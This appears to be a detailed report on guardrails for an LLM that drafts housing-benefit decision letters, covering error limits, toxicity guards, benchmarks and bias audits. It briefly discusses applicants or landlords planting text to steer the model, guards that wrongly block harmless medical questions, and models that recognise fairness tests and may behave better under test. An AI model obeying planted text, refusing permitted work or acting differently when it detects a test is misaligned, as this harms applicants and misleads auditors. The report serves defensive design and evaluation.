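> At most 0.1% of the letters that pass every check may state an income that the file does not support. This limit applies to English-language files with typed payslips, processed with the current model and prompt. A separate test covers files in which an applicant or landlord has planted text to steer the model. Each week, quality officers compare 150 randomly chosen letters with their files. The head of benefits corrects every error they find and contacts the household. If the estimated rate exceeds the limit, software stops showing recommendations to caseworkers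 until the head of benefits approves a fix.

A rule that includes a percentage should also state how many people it affects, because the official who signs the rule is accepting that number. For example, at 2,000 letters a day, 0.1% is two letters a day, or about 500 in a year of 250 working days.

Housing benefit already has a tolerated error rate in Britain. Local councils pay the benefit and central government reimburses them. The government guidance, *Part 2: Classification and recovery* (2024), sets limits on overpayments caused by a council's own mistakes and delays. If these come to no more than 0.48% of correct payments, the government reimburses them in full. Above 0.48% and up to 0.54%, it reimburses 40% of them, and above 0.54% it reimburses nothing. The lower rates apply to the whole total, not just the excess. In the guidance's example, a council that pays out £34,475,000 reaches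 the lower limit at £165,480 of these overpayments. One more pound would cut its reimbursement for them by about £99,000.

Councils can stay far below the limit. Rossendale Borough Council, in the north of England, reported spending £4.98 million on housing benefit so far in 2025/26, which put its lower limit at about £24,000. Its errors came to about £200.

The British rule precisely defines what counts as an error, how to calculate the rate and what happens above the limit, but it counts only overpayments. A council loses no money under the rule when it wrongly refuses a family, so an agency that applied the same rule to an LLM would have a financial reason to prefer refusals. Errors that harm applicants therefore need a separate limit.

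### How many clean tests a claim needs

Before launch, the agency wants evidence that its income error rate is below 0.1%. Suppose people check *n* letters and find no errors. If the true error rate is *p* and the tests are independent, the probability of finding no errors is (1−*p*)ⁿ. The conventional 95% upper bound is the value of *p* for which (1−*p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1−*p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1−*p*) is close to −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

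| Clean tests | 95% upper bound on the error rate | Faulty letters a day at that rate, out of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 60 |
| 300 | 1% | 20 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 2 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.2 |

A claim of less than 0.1% therefore requires about 3,000 clean tests. At 150 letters a week, the quality officers would need 20 weeks to collect that many, which is a reason to do most of the testing before launch. The limit of 1 demeaning letter in 10,000 would require 30,000 clean tests. If one test fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, and the 0.1% claim requires about 4,700 tests.

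Drug regulators use the rule for side effects that no one in a trial has had. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule also applies to subgroups. If 150 of the agency's 3,000 test files came from disabled applicants, finding no failures would put the bound for that group at 2%, compared with 0.1% for the full set.

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises asking how thorough the search for harm was before trusting a count of zero. Suppose the agency's testers notice only 70% of unsupported incomes. If they find none in 3,000 letters, the upper bound is 0.1% for the rate of errors they notice and about 0.14% for the true rate.

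The calculation also assumes that each test is an independent draw from the cases the system will meet in real use. If the agency rewords each of 100 files 30 times, it has 3,000 tests but may learn little more than it would from the original 100, and 100 clean files can only support a bound of 3%. If developers adjust the system until it passes a fixed set of tests, a clean result on that set is no longer strong evidence of how the system will handle new files, so they need a fresh set for the final count.

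Tests that differ from real use cannot support the claim, because the bound applies only to the kind of case the testers sampled. In tests by Singh and colleagues, the best model got 83.0% of values exactly right on ordinary text, but the best scores were 67.2% on scanned documents and 23.7% on meeting transcripts. The models received all of these sources as text, so weak image or speech recognition cannot explain the drop. An agency that tests only on typed payslips has no evidence of how well a model handles scanned letters from landlords. The agency also needs new tests when it changes the model or prompt.

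Attackers deliberately break the assumption by looking for the rare file that gets through. Amer and colleagues give a lower bound on the expected loss per use, which multiplies the probability that an adversary is behind it by the probability that the attack succeeds and the smallest loss from a success. If 1 application in 1,000 contains planted text, half of those attacks succeed and each success costs at least £5,000, the agency loses at least £2.50 per application on average. At 2,000 applications a day, that is at least £5,000 a day, however well the system handles files without planted text.

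### When rules conflict

Rules that are sensible individually can contradict each other. This happens often in benefit law because it usually states a general rule and scatters the exceptions over later articles. *CUTECat* (Goutagny, Fromherz and Monat, 2024) uses a simplified income tax as an example. The normal rate is 20%, but it is 10% for households that earn at most $10,000 and 15% for those with three or more children. It is unclear which rate applies to a household that meets both conditions. In ordinary code, that household's tax would depend on which exception the programmer tested first, and the conflict might go unnoticed.

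In Catala, a programming language for law, a program instead stops with a conflict error if two exceptions apply at once, even when both would give the same result. Lawyers and programmers can then decide which exception prevails. According to *Catala* (2021), they write that priority into the code before the program runs.

CUTECat searches for such conflicts before a claimant runs into one. It runs the program on an invented household and records each condition the program checks. It then reverses one condition, uses a solver to find a household that fits the new set, and repeats the process. On the French housing-benefit rules, which take up 19,655 lines of Catala including the text of the law, it generated 186,390 test cases in less than seven hours of computing time. Where possible, it uses round sums of money so that lawyers can check the results by hand. It only partly supports date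 calculations, which are important in benefit claims.

The agency's guardrails need the same treatment. MAS-Guard lets the strictest verdict win, which settles disagreements between checks on the same draft but helps less when holding a letter also breaks a rule. Suppose every refusal needs a signature and every applicant must have an answer within 14 days. On day 14, sending an unsigned refusal breaks the first rule, and holding it breaks the second. The agency should decide in advance that the signature takes priority, and that software moves the case to the front of a caseworker's queue on day 10.

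A fixed rule can also overrule an LLM that serves as a judge. In Temporal's programming guide *Post-LLM guardrail with hard-rule overrides*, an LLM labels each message "safe", "review" or "block". Ordinary code then searches the message for contact details and banned words and changes the label to "block" if it finds any. In the guide's example, the LLM labels an advertisement with an email address "safe", and the code overrides the label but keeps the LLM's reasoning. The code can only make a label stricter, and the LLM cannot cancel a block, so planted text that manipulates the LLM doesn't disable the rule.

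Fixed rules also cause errors, but consistent ones. A ban on email addresses, for example, would block every letter that gives an applicant an email address for appeals. The agency can fix this by permitting a short list of addresses, and it will find the problem sooner if someone regularly reads a sample of the blocked letters.

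## Blocking toxic output

The housing agency allows at most 1 in 10,000 released letters to demean the applicant. No exact rule can enforce that limit, so the agency needs a check that scores each draft and holds any that score above a threshold. Developers build such checks in five main ways.

### Five ways to score a draft

A word list is the cheapest guardrail against toxic output. Software checks every word of the draft against the list and usually holds the draft if a single word matches. The agency can adjust the check only by adding or removing words. In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) removed very common words from a public list of offensive words, then tested it on English sentences that other researchers had written to expose weak hate-speech detectors. The list missed 61% of hateful statements that contained no slurs or swear words.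 It also flagged 53% of harmless sentences that resembled hate, such as those that merely named a minority. With the common words restored, misses fell to 46% and false alarms rose to 70%.

A short list of slurs is worth having because there is no reason for a slur to appear in the model's output except in a quotation. No list, however, will catch the sentence about people who cannot keep a job.

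The next step up is a small classifier, a neural network trained on human-labelled texts. It gives the draft a score between 0 and 1 for each label, such as "threat" or "harassment". *Opir* (Stepanov and Smechov, 2026) describes a family of these classifiers, the smallest with fewer than 100 million parameters, whereas guard models typically have billions. Some of their labels are for harmless content, such as speech that opposes hate, so that training also covers acceptable text on sensitive subjects.

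Classifiers do badly on text unlike their training data. Stepanov and Smechov recount that classifiers trained on social media posts did much worse on chatbot conversations, and official letters probably differ from social media posts even more. When Sabadin and colleagues gave one classifier a hateful English statement and a harmless look-alike, the hateful one got the higher score only 52% of the time, so no threshold could reliably separate the two. The typical score for harmless look-alikes also ranged from 0.03 in French to 0.83 in Portuguese, so a threshold of 0.5 would pass the typical harmless sentence in French but hold the typical one in Portuguese.

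Guard models are LLMs that developers have trained further to judge safety. A guard model takes a written policy listing forbidden kinds of content, followed by the draft, and outputs a word such as "safe" or "unsafe", often with a category. Software can use the model's probability for "unsafe" as the score. On the same English comparison, a guard called PolyGuard gave the hateful statement the higher score 87% of the time. The agency can add a line to the policy about contempt for unemployed people, but a guard trained on other categories may not apply it reliably. Ramnauth and colleagues point out that fixed categories and finite training data limit what such filters can detect.

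A general LLM can also judge the draft against a definition of toxic language and return a verdict or a rating. The wording of that definition partly sets the threshold, because "could offend" will flag more letters than "clearly demeans". This kind of judge needs no training and can consider the whole file, but it is usually slower than a guard model. If it returns no usable verdict and the check fails closed, the letter has to wait.

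The fifth method, a probe, is a small classifier that works on an LLM's internal activity, the numbers it computes while processing text. Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026), in *Safety Beyond the Interface*, fed prompts to Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta. They trained a six-layer network to turn the 4,096 numbers in the model's final layer at the last token into a probability of harm. Running the probe adds almost no computation because the LLM has already produced the numbers. But the agency must run the model itself, since companies that sell access to a model rarely expose its internal activity. The agency also needs a new probe for each new model.

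The probe detected 81% of the harmful prompts in one set, with a precision of 86%. If half of the prompts were harmful, it also flagged about 13% of the harmless ones, which is far too many for a benefits office. The researchers tested only one model and only yes-or-no labels.

Whatever the method, the agency should set the threshold using its own letters. If 1 in 1,000 drafts is toxic, the check has to catch at least 90% of the toxic ones to reduce the rate to 1 in 10,000. Staff could collect 1,000 ordinary letters, write 200 demeaning ones, and have two people label each letter independently. They could then pick the highest threshold that catches comfortably more than 90% of the demeaning letters, count how many ordinary ones it holds back, and repeat the count on fresh letters. Two labellers are better than one because people disagree about what is hateful. In the French part of the test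 that Sabadin and colleagues used, native speakers labelled 55% of the supposedly harmless sentences hateful.

### What BELLS-O measured

The test results that suppliers publish tend to favour their own products. Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026), who do not sell guardrails, compared 33 systems from 17 developers in *BELLS-O*, some of them specialised guards and some general LLMs with a short prompt. The benchmark covers 11 categories of harm, including hate speech, self-harm, fraud and weapons. For output moderation, 23 systems judged 1,000 harmful and 300 harmless responses, and nearly all 23 did so five times.

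Five systems formed the leading group:

| System | Type | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Upper end of the 95% interval for false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | General LLM | 96.1% | 6.9% | 10.5% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | Guard model | 95.8% | 0.0% | 1.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | General LLM | 95.4% | 0.0% | 1.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | General LLM | 94.6% | 0.2% | 1.9% |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | Guard model | 94.3% | 0.3% | 1.9% |

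The differences in detection within this group are small enough to be chance, so false positives and speed matter more in choosing a guard. Qwen3Guard's detection rate also depends on the setting for its middle verdict, "controversial". The rate is 95.8% if that verdict counts as unsafe, but 88.8% if it counts as safe, which is below the 90% that the agency needs. Outside the leading group, Google's small ShieldGemma guard caught only 18% of the harmful responses. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b returned no verdict on about 7% of the responses. If it failed as often on the agency's letters, a check that fails closed would hold 140 of them a day for lack of a verdict.

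These figures are of little use for judging how well guards detect demeaning letters, because the output set contains no hate speech. Waibl and colleagues left it out because most of their hate-speech prompts were statements, and models tended to respond by agreeing, which added nothing new for a guard to detect. The ten remaining categories mostly cover dangerous help, such as instructions for fraud or violence, which a housing letter is unlikely to contain. The systems detected an average of 73% of hate speech in inputs. GPT-5.2 detected 64% of it, compared with 90% of harmful inputs overall. The benchmark also defines hate speech as an attack on a protected group, so the definition would not cover a letter that demeans people for being unable to keep a job.

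Another limit is that Waibl and colleagues kept only clear-cut cases. PolyGuard-Qwen wrongly flagged 0.3% of their harmless inputs, but it flagged 61% of Sabadin and colleagues' harmless English sentences, because those sentences resembled hate speech. The second test was difficult for the guard because its developers built it to judge requests to a chatbot under a broad safety policy. Still, a false-positive rate depends so heavily on the choice of harmless examples that the agency cannot use a benchmark's rate as its own.

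The test outputs were also artificial. An uncensored model from the Mistral family generated them all, and a second model reworded them. Waibl and colleagues added the rewording after a Mistral model did suspiciously well at detecting harmful inputs in their first run, apparently because a related model's style made them easier for it to detect. They checked this fix on the inputs, so Ministral's narrow lead on outputs deserves some caution, since it is also a Mistral model.

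An agency's model has had safety training and will rarely write a crude insult, so the toxic drafts it does produce will be subtle, and guards may be weakest at catching those. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) measured this effect on harmful requests. On one set of mildly worded requests, Llama Guard 3 caught 31% of those Google's Gemma 4 refused, but only 5% of those Gemma answered. All four guards tested showed this pattern, though one showed it only slightly. The agency's test set should therefore include any demeaning drafts its own model has produced, as well as those staff invent.

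### Why most flagged letters are acceptable

Even a guard as accurate as the leaders in BELLS-O would flag more good letters than toxic ones. At 2,000 letters a day, the agency writes 100,000 in 50 working days. If 100 of them are toxic, a check with PolyGuard's detection rate of 94.3% and false positive rate of 0.3% would catch about 94 toxic letters and flag about 300 of the 99,900 good ones. Its precision would be 94 out of 394, or 24%.

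With a detection rate of 96.1% and a false positive rate of 6.9%, Ministral would catch 96 toxic letters and flag about 6,890 good ones, so its precision would be about 1.4%. The agency would catch two more toxic letters but hold about 6,600 more good ones.

Precision is *bd*/(*bd* + (1−*b*)*f*), where *b* is the share of letters that are toxic, *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the false-positive rate. When toxic letters are rare, half of the flags are right only if *f* is about as small as *b*, here 0.1%. A test on 300 harmless outputs cannot show a rate that low, because even with no false alarms, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1%. Qwen3Guard's perfect score is compatible with a true false-positive rate of 1.3%, at which it would flag about 1,300 good letters and have a precision of 7%.

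Guards tend to raise more false alarms in real use than in tests on clear-cut examples. *PGuard* (2026) reports that variants of its guard, run on harmless text from real traffic, blocked between 2.3% and 2.8% of responses on average. With that false-alarm rate and PolyGuard's detection rate, the agency's precision would be between 3% and 4%. Benefit letters follow a few templates, so they may be easier to judge than chatbot traffic, but only a trial on real letters can show whether they are.

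Whether the agency meets the limit of 1 in 10,000 depends only on how well the guard detects toxic letters. The limit allows 10 toxic letters in 100,000, so the agency stays within it if the guard misses 6. If the guard detected demeaning letters only as well as the average system detected hate speech, 27 would get through, nearly three times the limit.

### Evidence that looks like abuse

Letters are the easier half of the problem. The agency's files contain threats, diagnoses and crime reports, and a caseworker needs to see them.

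Philosophers distinguish using a phrase from mentioning it. A landlord who writes a slur in a letter uses it, while a summary that quotes the letter mentions it. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024) notes that researchers had found by 2018 that comment filters wrongly flagged mentions, such as a moderator's note quoting a comment he had deleted. Guard models still make this mistake. In the tests by Sabadin and colleagues, the smallest version of Qwen3Guard flagged about 65% of sentences that quoted or mentioned hate in order to oppose it.

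Suppose 100 of the agency's 2,000 daily summaries quote abuse. If PolyGuard flagged 61% of these and 0.3% of the rest, it would hold 61 summaries that quote abuse and about 6 of the other 1,900, so the households with the worst landlords would wait longest.

Software can avoid many of these false alarms by separating quotations from the model's own words. The model has to mark each quotation and give its page. Software then compares the quotation with that page, character by character, and exempts it from the language check if it matches. An insult that the model invents and puts in quotation marks fails the comparison. So does a real quotation from a badly scanned letter, which a caseworker then has to compare by eye. The exemption should apply only to summaries, because a landlord's insult does not belong in a letter to the applicant.

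Guards also block harmless medical questions. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested several guards on 1,000 harmless questions from the US medical licensing exam. According to the paper's appendix, a small version of Llama Guard 3 blocked 6.4% of them and ShieldGemma blocked 1.3%, but the main results give 7.4% and 5.3%, so the gap between the two guards is uncertain. One of the questions Llama Guard blocked was about which drugs relieve breathing distress in dying patients. OpenAI's moderation service blocked at most 0.2% of the harmless questions, but it caught only 46% of the harmful ones.

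An applicant who needs a ground-floor flat may send a consultant's letter about such drugs. If an input guard blocks that page, the model writes its summary without the strongest evidence in the file. A caseworker should therefore read any blocked page before the case continues. The agency also has to check what its supplier blocks. In BELLS-O, the provider's own filter stopped Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash from answering on about a third of the harmful responses involving children. A file that describes child abuse could trigger the same kind of filter.

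Specialist language can also hide harm from a general guard. *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for ways to obscure high "haircuts" in asset valuations. In finance, a haircut is a reduction that allows for risk, so the request is about misleading investors. To train a guard for finance, medicine and law, the researchers collected 2,646 technical terms and had an LLM write harmful and harmless prompts around them. Three other LLMs categorized each prompt, and it was kept only if at least two agreed on the exact category. On 2,275 examples annotated by specialists, the guard beat WildGuard, a general guard, by up to 8.9% on prompts and 15.3% on responses.

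The method would carry over to housing law, but it improves the detection of misuse rather than insults. The labels can also be strict: Choi and colleagues label a question about arbitrage betting harmful, though they note that the practice is not always illegal. A guard with similar labels might flag a tenant's lawful question about withholding rent, so housing lawyers should review the harmless examples as carefully as the harmful ones.

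### Dialect and language

Toxicity classifiers misread African American English, as two 2019 studies described by Sabadin and colleagues show. Sap and colleagues found that classifiers trained on widely used datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in that dialect offensive. The labels were partly to blame, since annotators marked fewer tweets as offensive when they knew the likely dialect. Davidson and colleagues trained classifiers on five datasets and found the same bias with each one.

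Newer work suggests that adjusting the threshold does not fix this. *How AI Fails* (2025) tested a toxicity classifier on the same messages in different dialects and found that it flagged one group more at any threshold. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) traces part of the problem to the quality and toxicity filters that developers apply to LLM training text, which disproportionately remove African American English. That dialect makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in major datasets.

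The agency's model writes letters in standard English, so dialect appears mostly in applicants' own statements, both when they submit them and when a summary quotes them. An input guard should never reject a statement for its tone. The agency's bias tests should check whether holds affect one group more often than others.

Guards can miss far more hate in other languages than in English. Qwen3Guard 8B missed 9% of the English hate that contained no slurs or swear words, but 63% in Arabic and 77% in Hindi written in Latin letters. PolyGuard missed 1%, 16% and 40%, although its developers had trained it on both languages. Qwen3Guard also raised fewer false alarms in Hindi than in any of the other ten languages, so an agency that looked only at false alarms would conclude that the guard worked best for Hindi speakers.

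Sabadin and colleagues calculate that, if the usual error rate is 10%, testing about 200 examples per language gives an 80% chance of detecting a language whose error rate is 10 percentage points higher. Detecting a 5-point gap takes about 800. These numbers apply separately to harmful and harmless examples. Until the agency has enough tests in a language, a caseworker who reads that language should check every letter written in it.

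### Block, rewrite or escalate

Holding a flagged letter keeps its text intact but leaves the applicant waiting. Li and colleagues found a similar problem when Llama Guard blocked harmful medical questions before they reached a model. Without the guard, the model refused nearly all of the questions but usually added safe advice, and scored 96 out of 100 for safe helpfulness. When the guard's standard refusal replaced the model's answers, the score fell to 1.3.

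Rewriting is quick, and it is tempting because an insult looks like a matter of style. But a model that softens a letter can also soften the law in it:

| Original | Softer version | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| You must report any change in income within 14 days. | It would help us to hear about changes in your income. | A duty with a deadline became a request. |
| You knowingly gave a false address. | There was a mix-up over your address. | A finding of dishonesty became a mistake, so the applicant doesn't know what to challenge. |
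| We refuse your claim. You can appeal until 14 March. | We cannot help at the moment. Do get in touch if you are unhappy. | The refusal became vague, and the right to appeal disappeared. |
| The landlord wrote that he would burn the flat down. | The landlord was hostile. | A threat that may justify urgent rehousing disappeared. |

None of the originals is toxic, but a guard could flag any of them for sounding harsh. At a precision of 24%, automatic rewriting would alter 300 acceptable letters to repair 94 bad ones. Ramnauth and colleagues note that steering a model away from toxic words as it writes can also distort the meaning. Rewriting a quotation may change what the applicant said. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) found that six open models tended to continue in standard English even after text in African American English, most of all after double negatives such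 as "ain't nobody".

One fairly safe kind of rewrite is for software to delete a whole sentence that the guard has marked, provided the sentence contains no decision, reason, amount, date or appeal right. Software can locate these parts because they come from fixed templates and agency records. It would delete the sentence about people who cannot keep a job and leave the rest of the letter unchanged. The shortened letter then goes through every check again before a caseworker signs it.

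A person should review everything else. That means about 8 flagged letters a day at PolyGuard's rates, which one caseworker can read in a morning, but 140 at Ministral's. The caseworker needs to see the marked sentence, the category and the source page of any quotation, and should be able to release a good letter unchanged. Each release gives the agency a labelled false alarm from its own files, which it can use when it next sets the threshold.

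## Testing for bias and limiting it

Checking each decision letter on its own can catch a slur or a stated prejudice, but detecting unequal treatment requires comparing cases. For example, the model might refuse one applicant for irregular hours and approve another whose hours are just as irregular.

A counterfactual test runs the model on two versions of the same file that differ only in a sign of group membership, such as the applicant's name, and compares the outputs. An outcome test compares the results of real applicants from different groups. The agency needs both, because the counterfactual test isolates the name's effect on the model's output but doesn't show what happens to actual households.

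### Changing only the name

An LLM can be tested for bias by giving it the same case twice with one detail changed, such as the patient's background. This can't be done with a doctor treating a real patient. *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders* uses this method and attributes any difference between the two diagnoses to the changed detail. That inference is valid only if the model would have given the same answer twice to an unchanged case, and often it would not. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, cite an experiment that re-ran unchanged prompts on a clinical LLM agent. The agent chose a different action in 8.7% of the pairs, and in 17.9% when the decision was about caution with controlled drugs.

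To measure this ordinary variation, the agency could run each of 1,000 closed files three times, twice under one name and once under a name common in an ethnic minority. Suppose the recommendation changes in 85 files between the two identical runs and in 90 files when the name changes. These totals are too close to be evidence of bias by themselves. But random variation should move about as many files towards refusal as towards approval. If 60 of the 90 files go from approval to refusal under the minority name and only 30 go the other way, the name probably matters.

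McNemar's test uses only the files where the two names got different answers. Its statistic is (|*b* − *c*| − 1)²/(*b* + *c*), where *b* and *c* are the numbers of files that changed in each direction. Here it is 29²/90, or about 9.3. Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 in only about 5% of tests.

A single name is a poor stand-in for a group because it also suggests an age and a social class. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a benchmark for hiring, lending and medical triage, warns that its names do not isolate race for Hispanic applicants. Young and Matthews recommend using several names per group. They also cite a study of 14.8 million prompts in which different cues to the same group changed the answers differently, sometimes in opposite directions. The agency should repeat the test with other cues, such as a birthplace or a letter from a place of worship.

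A test that finds no bias may be too weak to detect it. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, checked their test by planting gaps of known size in the data. They measured a planted gap of 0.50 as 0.48, but could not tell a planted gap of 0.10 from zero. The agency can do the same by switching a few approvals to refusals under one set of names and checking whether the test detects the change.

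The format of a bias test can also create a gap between groups. In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) showed models pairs of résumés and made them pick one. The selection rate for minority candidates appeared to be 0.39 times the rate for Anglo candidates, but the gap vanished when the models could declare a tie. When forced to choose, the models had mostly picked whichever résumé came first. An agency whose model reads one file at a time should test it that way, with the same prompt and schema it uses for real decisions.

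Test files should also look like real ones, because a model that detects a test may behave better than it does in ordinary work. Vohra and Ravikiran showed models identical applications under different names and later asked what the request was for. The models' answers described it as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time, but only 2% of the time when the applications also differed in quality.

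### Comparing real outcomes

The usual benchmark for an outcome test comes from 1978 US hiring guidelines, which generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the most successful group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. Suppose the agency approves 60 of 200 applicants in group A (30%) and 42 of 200 in group B (21%). The ratio is 21/30, or 0.70, which is below the 0.80 threshold.

To see whether chance could explain the gap, the agency divides it by its standard error:

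*z* = (*p*ᴀ − *p*ʙ) / √[*p*(1−*p*)(1/*n*ᴀ + 1/*n*ʙ)]

Here *p* is the approval rate for both groups together, 25.5%. The standard error is about 4.4 percentage points, so *z* is about 2.1. If both groups had the same chance of approval, a gap at least this large would occur about 4% of the time. With 30 of 100 and 21 of 100 approved, the ratio is still 0.70, but *z* falls to about 1.5 and the probability rises to about 14%.

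| Approved in group A | Approved in group B | Ratio | *z* | What the agency can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 of 200 | 42 of 200 | 0.70 | 2.1 | Chance is an unlikely explanation, so the agency should look for the cause and stop showing recommendations meanwhile |
| 30 of 100 | 21 of 100 | 0.70 | 1.5 | The gap could be chance, so the agency needs more cases before it blames or clears the model |
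| 800 of 1,000 | 710 of 1,000 | 0.89 | 4.7 | The gap is almost certainly real, although the ratio passes the benchmark |

The last row shows why the four-fifths benchmark is a poor safety limit for an agency that approves most applicants. The approval ratio of 0.89 passes the benchmark, but the agency refuses 29% of group B and 20% of group A, so a member of group B is 45% more likely to be refused.

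A gap in these results may be justified, for example if more people in group B earn above the income limit. The agency can check by comparing applicants with similar incomes, rents and households, but it should adjust only for facts that the benefit rules make relevant. If the model was refusing people because of their postcode, adjusting for postcode would hide the bias.

### What recent audits found

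LLM bias in hiring has changed direction. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models, each on 24,024 pairs of applications for real US jobs. The applications in each pair were identical except for the name, which was distinctively Black on one and distinctively white on the other. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, advanced applications with white names 2.12 percentage points more often, a larger gap than the 1.6 points that an earlier field experiment found among large US employers. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names. Nine favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, although two of those results are not significant after correction for the number of models tested. Most of the later models also favoured women, Claude 3 Haiku by 5.80 points. These gaps are still unequal treatment, even though they favour groups that employers have often rejected.

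Vohra and Ravikiran sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and triage to five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, and found no clear gap in either direction. Chance alone would make about two of their 36 planned comparisons appear significant at the usual 5% level, so they required stronger evidence for each, and none met that standard. Their test could still have missed small effects on rankings in lending and triage.

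Lending produced the largest gaps. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) gave four small open models two versions of each of 8,373 real mortgage applications from areas with many minority residents. One version had the real neighbourhood's figures, and the other had figures from a mostly white neighbourhood with similar relative income in the same metropolitan area. Neither version gave the applicant's race. Three of the four models refused the minority-area version significantly more often. In New York, Llama 3.1 8B refused 54.7% of applications from Hispanic areas but 34.0% of the same applications with a white area's figures.

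The prompts stated the percentage of minority residents outright, and models with 7 or 8 billion parameters are weak by current standards. Yet the same Llama model had the largest gap in favour of Black names in the hiring audit by Gao and colleagues. An agency therefore cannot assume a model that passed a hiring test will treat housing applicants fairly.

Agarwal and colleagues also compared the reasons for refusal. Mistral 7B made nearly the same decisions for both versions, but when it refused both, it gave significantly more reasons for refusing the minority-area version in 12 of 15 comparisons. Each extra reason is another problem for the applicant to fix before reapplying. The housing agency can run the same comparison on its reason codes.

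Audits in health care have produced conflicting results. Young and Matthews tested 17 models in 24 configurations on descriptions of patients in pain, varying race and sex. None of their 1,386 comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple testing, and any differences in pain ratings were smaller than one point on a ten-point scale. The results for opioids were less certain, since the smaller of their two studies could not rule out gaps of about 20 percentage points. The choice of model and settings mattered far more than race or sex. Depending on that choice, the same white male patient received the higher opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses.

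An audit by Omar and colleagues, summarised in *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, did find large gaps. It gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions. The models recommended mental health assessments six to seven times as often for patients labelled LGBTQIA+, without clinical justification. The two audits tested different decisions, which may explain much of the disagreement. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* found that the bias of three Chinese models also varied by task. One of them, Qwen, suggested less pain medication for women but more hospital transfers for uninsured patients.

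The agency has to test its own model, prompt and files, even if it buys the model ranked "least biased". *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026) applied ten audit tools to ten models and found that the tools detected bias but disagreed about which models were worst. Their rankings agreed more than chance would predict only for age bias, and that agreement did not hold up under further checks.

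### Limits that software can enforce

An instruction to ignore ethnicity is a soft guardrail. Agarwal and colleagues tried three such instructions, including one that told the models that neighbourhood demographics must not influence the decision. None reduced the gaps consistently, and some widened them. Deleting the two neighbourhood fields would have removed the gaps, because the two versions of the prompt would then have been identical, and with the researchers' settings the models always gave the same answer to the same prompt.

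The agency can use the same kind of hard guardrail to keep names, nationalities and photographs from the model. Software replaces the name with a case number before the model reads the file and restores the name when the letter is ready. The agency keeps the protected traits for outcome tests in a separate store that the model cannot read. Some traits have to stay in the file, however, because a disability or the children's ages may affect how much benefit a household should get.

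Proxies, facts that stand in for a protected trait, also remain. Chen and Xiao wrote 620 invented résumés with no names and the same declared language. Nine open models identified the intended ethnic background about 76% of the time from the text about community work, activities and interests. They were always right when the clues were explicit, but only 9% to 69% of the time, depending on the model, when the clues were faint. When the models then scored the candidates' suitability, scores differed between groups by less than 0.13 points out of 100, so a model that can infer a background does not necessarily use it. But every résumé met all the mandatory criteria, and harder choices might produce larger gaps.

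Fixed scoring criteria reduce the influence of proxies. The model answers the same narrow questions about every file, such as "What gross pay does each payslip show?", and never a broad one such as "Is this applicant reliable?" Each refusal code also has a condition that software can check. For example, the code for excessive income is valid only if the calculated income is above the limit. A vague code should never be enough for a refusal, because an applicant can hardly contest a reason such as "other". In the mortgage audit, the anti-bias instructions widened the gap in how often models gave that reason. The agency's software can reject the code "other" and send the case to a caseworker.

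Ordinary code should then apply the final rule. If the model extracts the same income, rent and household size for two applicants, the code gives them the same result, whatever their names. Bias can still enter through the extraction. Suppose the model misreads 4% of handwritten payslips and 1% of printed ones, and people in one ethnic group more often work for small employers who write payslips by hand. That group will be wrongly refused more often even though the code treats everyone's extracted data the same way, so the agency should compare extraction errors between groups as well as approvals.

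The release step can also halt a batch when a gap exceeds a set limit. The agency's policy allows a gap of 3 percentage points between comparable applicants. If approval rates are near 75%, distinguishing a gap of that size from chance takes about 1,600 applicants in each group. A group that submits 200 applications a day reaches that number in eight working days.

A daily check can therefore catch only large failures. With 200 applicants in each group, the standard error is about 4.3 points, so the agency might halt the batch when the gap reaches 13 points, or three standard errors. If there were no real bias, chance would trigger this halt about once in 370 comparisons. One comparison a day would cause less than one false halt a year, but ten a day would cause about seven.

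During a halt, the software hides the model's recommendations and holds every unsent refusal, while approvals go out as usual. Caseworkers decide the held cases from the files, because a person who sees a biased recommendation may adopt it. Only a named official can restart the system, after someone has found the cause.

### Why fairness measures conflict

The agency still has to choose which measure to equalise across groups, and some reasonable choices are incompatible. Suppose 1,000 people apply from each group, and 600 in group A and 400 in group B are eligible. If the system approves 90% of eligible applicants and 10% of ineligible ones in both groups, its error rates are equal, but it approves 58% of applicants in group A and 42% in group B.

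| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible applicants | 600 | 400 |
| Approvals | 580 | 420 |
| Share of eligible applicants approved | 90% | 90% |
| Share of ineligible applicants approved | 10% | 10% |
| Share of approved applicants who are eligible | 93% | 86% |
| Share of refused applicants who are eligible | 14% | 7% |

The error rates are equal, so an eligible person has the same chance of approval in either group. But the ratio of approval rates is 0.72, which fails the four-fifths benchmark. A refused applicant in group A is also twice as likely to have been eligible as one in group B.

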